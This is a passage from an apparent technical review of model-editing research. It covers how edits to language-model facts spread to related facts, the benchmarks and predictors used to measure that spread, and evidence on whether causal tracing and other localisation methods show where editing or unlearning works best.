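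Edits could still be cleaner if each neuron had one function and an edit changed only a single neuron's column of $W_2$. The edit would then change the layer's output for another fact only in proportion to how strongly that fact activates the neuron, so a fact that doesn't activate it would be unaffected in that layer. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, use edits of this kind to stop models from reciting passages of training text. With at most five such changes per passage, about 24 per cent of 634 passages remained recoverable from OLMo-7B, compared with 32 per cent with the closest earlier method. But as they point out, the change applies wherever the model uses the neuron. For example, changing a neuron whose only function is to represent "capital city" could affect facts about some 200 countries.

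The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues suggested that an edit could damage facts unrelated to its target. Cammarata argues instead that neurons grow by branching into related patterns, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". If Cammarata is right, the facts most at risk would be those with a visible connection to the target, and people who edit models could check those facts first.

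## Wanted and unwanted spread between connected facts

An edit to one fact should also change some of the facts connected to it. Suppose someone edits a model to give Lyon as the capital of France. The model should then name Lyon as the capital of the country Emmanuel Macron leads and place the French capital on the Rhône instead of the Seine. It should still give the euro as France's currency, Berlin as the capital of Germany and Paris as the home of the Eiffel Tower.

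The edit doesn't settle the answers to many other questions. The French president may now live in Lyon, but a government doesn't have to sit in the capital. The Dutch government sits in The Hague, although the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam. The capital of France in 1900 is still Paris if France has just moved its capital, as Brazil did in 1960, but it is Lyon if Lyon has always been the capital.

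Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, call this the problem of many possible worlds. In their example, an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, which leaves open whether both are American, both Canadian or both something else. Most edits make the problem worse because they contain only a prompt and a new answer, with no date, source or explanation. The right conclusion also depends on the model's other beliefs. A model that believes governments always sit in capitals should move the president to Lyon, but one that knows the Dutch government sits outside its country's capital should be less sure.

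Nobody can write a complete list of what should follow from an edit, so tests of wanted spread cover only the consequences that somebody could write down. In the literature, the term "ripple effects" covers both wanted and unwanted spread, though some papers use it only for the consequences that should follow and others only for the damage.

### Four ways to test for spread

The best-known test of wanted spread is RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. It has six criteria, which look like this for the Lyon edit:

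| Criterion | Example | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Lyon is the capital of which country? | France |
| Compositionality I (a fact about the new answer) | Which river flows through the capital of France? | The Rhône |
| Compositionality II (a fact that leads to the subject) | What is the capital of Emmanuel Macron's country? | Lyon |
| Subject aliasing | What is the capital of the French Republic? | Lyon |
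| Relation specificity | What is the currency of France? | The euro |
| Preservation (other answers to the same question survive) | None, since France has only one capital | |

Preservation applies when a question has several right answers. For instance, if an edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, the model should still name Tyka Nelson as his sister.

Cohen and colleagues generated the RippleEdits questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using hand-written rules for 54 relations. They score a question only if the edit worked and the model knew the relevant facts before the edit. All the questions stay within two hops of the edited entities, where a hop is a step between two facts that share an entity. As Cohen and colleagues point out, an edit to the capital of France shouldn't alter the population of Poland, but RippleEdits doesn't check for such distant changes.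 A check would be hard to build because there is no automatic way to decide which distant facts an edit should affect.

Other benchmarks, such as MQuAKE, concentrate on multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts. For example, answering "Which river flows through the capital of the country that Emmanuel Macron leads?" requires three facts. These questions are good for detecting edits that work only on their own prompts, but they don't show which step failed when the answer is wrong, or whether the edit caused damage elsewhere.

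Researchers can test for that damage with prompts about neighbouring facts. For the Lyon edit, they could ask for the capitals of Germany and Spain to check whether the model now gives Lyon as the capital of other countries too. CounterFact's neighbouring prompts concern other subjects, so they would miss damage to what the model knows about France's currency, even though facts about the edited subject suffered most in experiments by Takahashi and colleagues. If the test only compares the probabilities of "Berlin" and "Lyon" for Germany, a model that now answers "Munich" could still pass.

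A more sensitive test compares the full distribution over the next word before and after the edit. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p) = \sum_v p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p(v)}$$

where $p_0(v)$ and $p(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ in the original and the edited model. Suppose that the edit lowers the probability of "Berlin" as Germany's capital from 90 to 50 per cent and scales up all the other words equally. Berlin is still the top answer, so most tests would register no change, but the divergence is 0.37 nats.

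Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, use this measure both to test edits and to train them. Ordinary fine-tuning can make "Lyon" more likely either by raising its score or by lowering the scores of other words, and it continues to do so after "Lyon" is already clearly the most likely word. KLOD stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches a set level, 85 per cent in the main experiments. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the other words, and any change in the predictions at earlier positions in the prompt.

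After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, KLOD preserved 44.75 per cent of the original model's predictions on unrelated prompts, compared with 1.87 per cent for a strong fine-tuning method without these penalties. The average divergence at the answer was 1.1 with KLOD and 10.1 with the fine-tuning method. Over 99 per cent of the edits succeeded with both methods, but KLOD's edits carried over to rephrased prompts 47 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for the fine-tuning method. Most of KLOD's improvement in preserving predictions came from the penalty on relative probabilities, without which it preserved only 9.15 per cent of them.

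The divergence measures how much a prediction has changed, not whether it should have changed. For "The capital of Emmanuel Macron's country is", a large value is desirable, and where the original model was wrong, a small value means the error remains. KLOD's penalty also has an odd effect at the edited prompt itself. If Paris had 90 per cent of the probability before the edit and Lyon had 1 per cent, an edit that raises Lyon to 85 per cent and keeps the other answers in the same proportions to each other leaves Paris with about 14 per cent. Paris is still a strong runner-up, which looks more like suppression than erasure.

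None of these tests can score the question about the president's home. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by building an artificial setting. They trained a transformer from scratch on noisy sentences generated from Wikidata facts, and fitted a Bayesian statistical model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit, and the edited transformer's probabilities consistently diverged from it. However, this result concerns a simplified world and a model trained on nothing else.

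### RippleEdits scores from 2023 to 2026

In the 2023 experiments, methods that change the weights did poorly at both spreading an edit and containing it. Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND (which trains a second network to turn gradients into edits) on models with up to 20 billion weights, and average scores were between 38 and 66 per cent. After editing with ROME, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 26.5 per cent of the logical generalisation questions and about 38 per cent of each kind of compositional question. It also correctly answered only 38 per cent of the relation specificity questions, which test facts that should have stayed the same. Aliases were the exception, with scores of at least 87 per cent in every setting.

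In samples of 200 failures from each of three models edited with ROME, the model gave the original answer in 20 to 27 per cent of cases. In the rest, it gave another wrong answer, an irrelevant one, or text such as "unknown". After the Lyon edit, a model that failed a question about the river in France's capital would therefore be more likely to give one of these responses than to answer "the Seine".

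Cohen and colleagues got much better results by putting the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence that began "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. On the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, this method beat ROME by 29 points on average, and with it GPT-3 averaged between 78 and 90 per cent. More recent work makes this look less like a general solution. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models updated facts that conflicted with what they had learned, then set them multi-step problems about general knowledge, code and mathematics. The models sometimes did worse than with no updated facts, and their performance fell further as they received more.

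Newer editors also change facts that should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing editors on RippleEdits with GPT-J. On average, 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed with the edit did, and 64.7 per cent of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. AlphaEdit made more of the wanted changes than ROME (67 per cent against 60) but also more of the unwanted ones (71 against 66).

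These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, because the scoring differs. The main 2026 comparison also gave every editor the related facts in the same batch as the main edit. An editor given the facts about both Lyon and the Rhône has an easier task than one given only the fact about Lyon. Even with this help, AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B scored 61, 43 and 63 per cent on the three measures of wanted spread, and 56 and 41 per cent on the two measures of preservation, although 99 per cent of the edits succeeded. Llama 3 8B was the largest model in the comparison. Today's leading models might do better, since ROME's scores rose with model size in the 2023 tests, but the comparison didn't include them.

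### Similar gradients and similar representations

If people could predict which facts an edit will disturb, they could test or protect those facts first. One idea is to compare gradients. Write $P(a_x\mid q_x)$ for the probability of answer $a_x$ to question $q_x$. A small training step of size $\eta$ that makes $a_x$ more likely changes the probability of another answer $a_y$ by approximately

$$\Delta P(a_y\mid q_y) \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta P(a_x\mid q_x)\cdot\nabla_\theta P(a_y\mid q_y)$$

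where $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. If the two gradients point the same way, training on one fact also strengthens the other. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, use the cosine of the angle between the gradients as a predictor, which they call GradSim.

On RippleEdits questions whose answers should change, GradSim had a correlation of up to 0.85 with how well ROME and MEMIT edits spread, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The points fell into two clusters, probably successful and unsuccessful edits, so some of that correlation may reflect the gap between the clusters. For facts that should stay the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation. GradSim is therefore more useful for predicting whether an edit will spread to facts that should change than whether it will damage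 facts that shouldn't.

Gradient similarity also helps to explain some strange errors. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the original and negated sentences were very similar, so an update to one also affected the other. When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the edited models tended to say "Syria" again instead of "Arabic", and the wrong answer had the higher gradient similarity. When Qin and colleagues edited a bilingual model in either Chinese or English and asked about the fact in the other language, similarity was close to zero and the edit mostly failed to carry over. By analogy, the Lyon edit might make a model say that the capital of France is not Lyon, or that the river through the capital is called Lyon, while the model still answers Paris when asked in Chinese.

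Computing a gradient for every fact is expensive, since each has as many entries as the model has weights. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, compare representations instead. Their measure, CLaRE, takes the residual stream at the last token of each subject, in the deepest of the layers that causal tracing links to factual recall, and computes the cosine between the two vectors. In tests with five editing methods on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, CLaRE's rank correlation with the size of the change in the other fact was between 0.70 and 0.92. GradSim's was between 0.31 and 0.69. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put all the pairs in the same order.)

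CLaRE may perform less well in practice than in its test. Baser and colleagues chose the 1,000 test pairs for each model to cover a wide range of changes, and pairs that differ a lot are easier to rank than the many ordinary pairs in which almost nothing changes. A layer-by-layer analysis in the same paper, supposedly of the same pairs, gives correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3. CLaRE also doesn't indicate the direction of a change, so it can't separate wanted spread from damage. Hu and colleagues found that similarity between raw keys predicts interference poorly, which is hard to reconcile with CLaRE's strong results from the raw residual stream. Both findings may hold, since keys and stream vectors are different things and CLaRE's test also includes the effects of later layers.

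Baser and colleagues used CLaRE to map 11,427 facts. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 others, or 11 per cent of the collection. Within one large cluster, 88 per cent of the links joined facts about different subjects. Protecting only the other facts about Winslet would miss most of the 1,257 similar facts. Baser and colleagues haven't yet tested whether using the map in an editing method helps.

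Results from Huang and colleagues support the idea that wanted and unwanted spread need different predictors. With most editors, wanted changes were more frequent where facts had moved together during the original training, but moving together was only weakly linked to damage. Damage was more frequent where the edited fact's key was close to the keys of facts that should stay the same. Wanted changes worked best when keys were moderately close. When two keys were very close but their facts needed different new values, fewer changes succeeded.

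### Popular answers

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a simpler predictor, the popularity of a fact's answer. It introduces FactProp, a graph of 432,562 facts about some 100,000 entities. A language model proposed the facts, and a separate step checked each one against Wikidata. The graph includes only questions with one clear answer. An answer's popularity is the number of facts in the graph that point to it, so "United States" is extremely popular. This count correlates moderately (0.41 on a logarithmic scale) with how often the answer's name appears in Wikipedia.

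Zhang and colleagues tested four Qwen and Gemma models, with 2, 9, 27 and 31 billion weights. Their example edit, also used in this section, changes France's capital to Lyon. For each edit, they wrote 150 questions and answers that state the new fact in different ways, and added 400 about distant facts and 100 from other domains to limit the damage. They then trained the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them, here the query and value matrices of the attention heads. To measure the spread, they sampled up to 30 other facts at each distance from one to five hops and kept those that the model had answered correctly before the edit. The flip rate is the share of these that the edited model got wrong.

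The flip rate was 36 per cent, pooled over all four models and about 139,000 pairs of edited and tested facts. It was highest in the 9-billion-weight model, at 52 per cent, and lowest in the largest, at 21 per cent. In all four models, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones, even when the edited fact was obscure.

Similar names explain very little of this. Zhang and colleagues compared the names of the edited and tested entities letter by letter, and the correlation between similarity and flipping was only 0.05. Among facts at the same distance from the same edit, the average correlation was zero. Pairs with nearly identical names did flip 64 per cent of the time, but they made up less than 1 per cent of all pairs. Their flipping resembles the overlap between Mayakovsky and Bukovsky that Hu and colleagues found.

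The paper's second claim, that edits *to* popular facts do more damage, is less well supported. Zhang and colleagues report that the pattern was clearest in the 9-billion-weight Qwen model. But in their later experiment on the same model, with ten edits of each kind, the average flip rate was higher after edits to rare facts (85.1 per cent) than after edits to popular ones (80.5 per cent).

Even the first claim may partly reflect the type of relation rather than popularity, because facts with very popular answers often belong to a few types, such as the country in which a city lies. If 150 training examples about one city's country teach the model to give the new country too often, as in the DiCaprio errors, its answers to questions about other cities will change too, and most of these questions have popular answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate popularity from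 the type of relation. Cohen and colleagues got more mixed results in 2023, using a different measure. Edits to subjects with popular Wikipedia pages were worse at producing the logical consequences but better at preserving other answers to the same question.

### Spread through the graph or general damage

A flip rate of 36 per cent could mean that errors spread from one fact to another, which would be alarming. It could also mean that the training did general damage, in which case facts near the edit flip mostly because facts throughout the model do.

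Zhang and colleagues planned to test whether general collapse could explain the flips, using a fixed set of 50 control questions unrelated to the edits. If the models still answered these correctly, collapse couldn't be the explanation. But the paper gives no score for the control questions, so collapse remains a possible explanation.

The other results suggest that much of the damage is general. In the later experiment on the 9-billion-weight Qwen model, the flip rate was 94 per cent at one hop, 80 per cent at two and 75 per cent at five, so closeness to the edit accounts for at most the 19-point difference between the first hop and the fifth. This comparison is rough because hubs such as "United States" connect so many facts that five hops may not be very far.

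Facts that share no entity with the edits provide a better comparison. After batches of 100 edits from CounterFact, 90 per cent of these facts flipped in the same Qwen model and 76.5 per cent in Gemma 4 31B. After 100 edits from MQuAKE, the rates were 90 per cent for Qwen and 9 per cent for Gemma. A hundred edits do more harm than one, so these rates don't translate directly to the main experiment. They do show that this kind of training can flip most facts that have no connection to the edits through the graph, although Gemma's low rate on MQuAKE shows that it doesn't always do so.

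The scoring may also raise the flip rate. It requires an exact match with an accepted name, so if a model starts answering in full sentences, its correct answers would count as errors. It also counts every change from the old answer as an error, even where the edit might justify the change, as with the home of the French president.

In an earlier study, *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) edited GPT2-XL and measured its perplexity on a graph of about 30,000 facts. They also found no consistent relationship between distance in the graph and damage. After 200 scattered edits with MEMIT, for example, perplexity rose by about 1 on facts one or two hops away and by 4 on facts with no connection to the edits. It therefore seems unsafe to read FactProp's flip rates as a measure of how far errors travel. They are better evidence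 that fine-tuning a model on one false fact can do a lot of harm, and that this harm disproportionately affects facts with popular answers.

### Protecting facts and spreading edits

If facts with popular answers are the most vulnerable, it makes sense to protect them first. PopAnchor, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, chooses up to 100 questions with popular answers, called anchors, and adds a penalty to the training objective:

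$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{edit}} + \lambda\sum_{x\in\mathcal{A}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of anchors and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The penalty discourages the model from changing its answers to the anchors, in the hope that this also steadies facts that aren't among them. The flip rates, in per cent, were as follows:

| Facts tested | Model | No anchors | Random anchors | Popular anchors |
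|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactProp, one to five hops | Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8 | 74.7 | 68.0 |
| CounterFact | Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9 | 76.4 | 72.1 |
| CounterFact | Gemma 4 31B | 76.5 | 68.5 | 55.7 |
| MQuAKE | Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7 | 48.3 | 41.4 |
| MQuAKE | Gemma 4 31B | 9.3 | 35.1 | 6.2 |

Popular anchors gave the lowest flip rate in every row, but in three of the five, most of the tested facts still flipped. The results can also be unstable. In the last row, random anchors nearly quadrupled the flip rate, although they are meant to keep the model's answers the same. With one batch of edits per benchmark, a difference of 4 to 7 points between random and popular anchors could easily be noise. On the FactProp questions, even anchors with the rarest answers did better than random ones, with a flip rate of 71.6 per cent, which doesn't fit the idea that popularity is what matters.

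One can also repair the damage afterwards. Wang and colleagues found the facts that an edit had disturbed most and edited them back to their original answers. Restoring the worst five reduced perplexity substantially, but restoring ten was slightly worse than restoring five, presumably because each repair is itself an edit with side effects.

Neither approach helps an edit spread. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to do this. For example, one rule says that the first lady of the United States is the president's spouse, so an edit that changes the president leads to a second edit that changes the first lady. In the 2026 comparison on Llama 3 8B, adding this method to AlphaEdit raised the three scores for wanted spread by 2 to 5 points.

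Joint neighbourhood optimisation, the method of Huang and colleagues, tries to do both jobs at once. For each edit, it first lists related facts that should change and related facts that should stay. It then chooses new values $v_i$ for the edit and all the facts that should change, by minimising

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i\mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\,\lVert v_i - Wk_i\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2$$

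Here $k_i$ is the key of fact $i$, $o_i$ is its new answer, $W$ is the matrix to edit, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. The first term makes the new answers likely. The second keeps each shift small, especially when $d_i$ is large, meaning that the fact's key points in nearly the same direction as the key of a fact that should not change. The third discourages very different values for facts with similar keys, where $s_{ij}$ is larger. A gate then checks whether the chosen values would produce the right answers and rejects the edit if too many would not. An update in the style of AlphaEdit writes the accepted values into the matrix.

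On Llama 3 8B, this method scored 72, 58 and 73 per cent on wanted spread, compared with bests of 63, 49 and 69 for earlier methods. Its two preservation scores were 72 and 64 per cent, up from earlier bests of 59 and 50. The second and third terms seem to work as Huang and colleagues intended. Removing the second lowered the preservation scores by 16 and 19 points, and removing the third lowered each wanted-spread score by about 11 points.

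The gate rejected 3.7 per cent of the edits, which lowered edit success from 99 to 96 per cent. Every other score rose by 5 to 7 points, even though the rejected edits counted as failures. The most likely explanation is that a few bad edits in a sequence of 839 can spoil the results of many others.

The method depends on a person or program listing the consequences in advance. In an audit of 200 RippleEdits requests, 92.5 per cent of the lists were judged valid, but RippleEdits leaves out cases where nobody knows what should follow.

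There is also a geometric limit on edits that must preserve another fact exactly. Huang and colleagues prove that the largest shift such an update can give the edited fact is proportional to $\sqrt{1-d_i^2}$. At $d_i = 0.6$, this is 80 per cent of its value at $d_i = 0$, and at 0.99 it is only 14 per cent. France's capital and its currency share a key in prompts that begin with the country's name, so $d_i$ is 1 and an update that preserves one exactly cannot shift the other.

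## Whether knowing where knowledge sits tells you where to change it

ROME changes one MLP layer, and somebody has to choose which. In GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, people usually choose layer 6, because experiments suggest that models recall facts at around that depth. Many unlearning methods follow the same plan. They score the weights by how much each seems to contribute to the unwanted knowledge, then train only the highest scorers. The plan makes sense if four things are true:

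1. A piece of knowledge sits in an identifiable part of the network.
2. Existing methods can find that part.
3. Changing that part is the best way to change the knowledge.
4. Changing only that part spares everything else.

A fact might have a definite location that nobody can yet find, or researchers might find the location and still get better results by editing somewhere else.

### Causal tracing

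The choice of layer for ROME comes from causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced together with the editing method. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about and "Seattle" becomes unlikely. The third run keeps the noise but replaces the activation at one position and one layer with the recording from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual. The gain in probability is the indirect effect of that activation:

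$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If the gain is large, the restored activation must carry much of the information that the noise destroyed. Repeating the third run for every position and layer maps where that information is.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT2-XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what the MLPs had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, but this is expected because the model produces its answer there.

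To test whether the MLPs were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored activations while fixing the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, though restoring higher layers still did. Fixing the attention outputs in the same way did not have this effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the model's information about a subject at the subject's last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

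Tracing tests activations, though, and an edit changes weights. The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything the first 15 layers added, so a large effect there shows that the information is present by that point, but an earlier layer may have supplied it. Looking at the MLPs alone narrows down the source, but an MLP's output also depends on its input. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) describes causal tracing as often having low precision and the components behind a fact as typically spread over many layers.

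Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If that is right, a fact may well have a location, but only because training happened to put it there, and editing a different middle layer could change the fact just as well.

### Tracing and the best layer to edit

If tracing finds a fact and the fact's location is the best place to change it, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT edit successfully.

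For each fact, they used ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer. They measured the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that restoration recovered. (For one Space Needle prompt, the noise had lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 to 0.1 per cent.) Their measure of success was the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

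$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse on facts that tracing located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The edit layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

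The ROME result alone is weaker than it looks. The average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects the failure at layer 28. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and included tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact as well as inserting a false one. Across all these combinations of method and task, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

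Tracing was most informative in a task that Hase and colleagues designed to resemble tracing, which trains the model to give the right answer even when noise hides the subject. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. The conclusion held for GPT2-XL and for a method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for a score that measures damage to neighbouring facts, so tracing doesn't identify the layer that best spares other knowledge either. Hase and colleagues tested no model larger than GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and used only facts that fit into a short prompt.

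Their explanation is close to the conjecture by Meng and colleagues: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because all layers add to the same running sum. Holmov and colleagues measured a greatly enlarged contribution after a ROME edit, which fits this explanation, since a large enough vector can outweigh the old answer wherever it comes from.

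This also undermines the reverse argument, that a successful edit is evidence that researchers have found the right place. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined a well-known method for making models more truthful. The method picks 16 of their model's 1,024 attention heads, those whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, and adds a fixed vector to the output of each. With this method, editing the chosen heads worked far better than editing 16 random ones, which often had no noticeable effect.

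But the recipe computes its vectors from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads, so it may suit those heads better. Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as training all the heads together. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these each matched the result of training all the heads, though none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false. Truthfulness is a broad tendency, which may be easier to shift from many places than a single fact is. Still, if five separate heads can each control a behaviour, being able to control it from one of them is very little evidence of where it sits.

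### Unlearning when the right weights are known

Tracing might fail because it finds the wrong place, in which case a better method could fix the problem, or because knowing the right place doesn't tell you where to edit. To separate these possibilities, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, put knowledge into weights they chose. They used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B with the TOFU dataset, which contains 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors. The models had to forget a tenth of the pairs.

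Lee and colleagues began with three existing methods for finding the relevant weights. Each method scored the neurons' columns of $W_2$, and NPO then trained only the top 10 per cent. Unlearning methods are hard to compare because one can nearly always make a model forget more by damaging it more. They therefore blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5 per cent, measured forgetting and retention at each step, and took the area under the resulting curve. A higher score means a better trade-off. On Llama, the three methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525, against 0.529 for a random 10 per cent of the columns. On OLMo, they scored between 0.508 and 0.542, against 0.582 for random columns.

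In the main experiment, they first trained a model on the material to keep. They then trained only a random 10 per cent of its columns on the material to forget, so that whatever the model learned from it had to be in those columns. Finally, they unlearned that material in two ways, once by changing the same columns and once by changing a different random 10 per cent.

Knowing the right columns made no measurable difference. Lee and colleagues compared the right and wrong columns using four unlearning methods on both models, and the average scores never differed by more than 0.007. Each set of columns scored better in four of the eight comparisons. With five runs of each, the experiment could have missed a small advantage, but it is unlikely to have missed one large enough to justify the effort of finding the weights.

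One possible reason is that these methods train on the model's outputs, so they set no direct target for the chosen columns. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained Llama to reproduce, layer by layer, the MLP outputs of the model trained without the forget set. Training the wrong columns reproduced these outputs about as well as training the right ones.

An edit can remove a fact on one prompt even if it changes weights that don't store the fact. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and training stored a fact by adding a vector $u$ to the first neuron's column. A prompt with the key $(2,1)$ then retrieves $2u$. Subtracting $u$ from the first column removes this output, and so does subtracting $2u$ from the second, since $2u - 1\cdot 2u = 0$. But if a different wording has the key $(2, 0.5)$, the first edit still removes everything, while the second leaves $2u - 0.5\cdot 2u = u$, half the original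 amount.

The first repair erases the knowledge, while the second only suppresses it. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting by the models' outputs and didn't try to recover the lost knowledge, so their experiment could easily have missed this difference. It is strong evidence that you can stop a model from giving an answer without editing the right weights, but it leaves open whether you need to edit them to stop the answer from returning.

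### Looking a fact up and carrying it to the output

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but they attribute this to the kind of component it finds. When a model reads an athlete's name, certain MLP layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract the sport from the stream and turn it into the next word. Tracing ranks components by their effect on the output, so Guo and colleagues expected it to favour the later ones. Editing those would block the usual route to the answer but leave the sport in the stream, where the model could still use it to answer a different kind of question.

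They tested this on Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. One set of experiments used a list of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the MLP layers over which the probes' accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many different answers for probing, so they first identified the heads and MLPs that directly affect the final scores, and then the MLPs that contribute most through those components. They fine-tuned the chosen parts to make the model give new answers, with extra training on other facts and general text to limit the damage. For comparison, they did the same with parts chosen by tracing, with randomly chosen parts, and with the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random choices all contained the same number of weights.

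The clearest results came from edits that gave 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport. Guo and colleagues made the edits with one kind of prompt, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over to any meaningful extent, with an accuracy more than 40 per cent above that of edits made elsewhere. They then retrained the edited models on the correct sport for half of the athletes and asked about the other half. The models recovered as much as 63 per cent of the old answers after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so the 20 per cent figure suggests that those models mostly kept giving the new answers.

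Probing gave the same result. After edits guided by tracing, a probe on the early layers could still recover the athlete's original sport with a peak accuracy of almost 100 per cent, while edits to the lookup layers left the least information about it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the lookup layers for this task were also chosen using probes. The tests using questions and retraining don't have this problem.

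The advantage disappeared when the task was to reassign every player of one sport to golf, where most choices of where to edit did about equally well on the tests. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers again did best on multiple-choice questions and caused slightly fewer errors on neighbouring facts. But retraining did not restore the CounterFact answers after any of the edits, so only the athlete tests provide evidence that lookup edits last longer.

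Lee and colleagues found that any tenth of the columns was as good as any other, but this need not contradict these results. They drew both of their sets at random from the whole model, so both contained about the same share of early, middle and late layers, whereas Guo and colleagues compared different depths. Hase and colleagues also compared depths, and found that the choice of layer was by far the best predictor of success. All three studies fit the reading that an edit's success depends on the stage of recall at which it intervenes, and much less on whether it hits the particular weights within that stage that hold the fact.

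*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts from hundreds of "concept vectors" in two open models. Each is a single vector among the weights that encodes one concrete concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors, but ablating them directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less susceptible to attacks. This knowledge came from ordinary training and was not planted, so at least some of what a model learns that way has a location worth finding. However, the benchmark contains only concepts for which such a vector was found, so it doesn't show how common these vectors are.

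The best depth also depends on what one wants the model to learn. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained small LoRA corrections in the early, middle or late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, or in all layers at once. The model learned new names for existing concepts almost as well with only the early layers trained as with all of them (97 per cent against nearly 100). With early-layer training, it also avoided using the new name where it didn't belong in 68 per cent of cases, against 40 per cent when all layers were trained, but it was 44 points worse at using the name in new kinds of sentence. For facts, training the early layers worked badly and training the late layers worked best of the three, though training all layers worked better still. These late layers come well after the ones that ROME usually edits, but teaching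 a model something new may be a different problem from replacing something it already knows.

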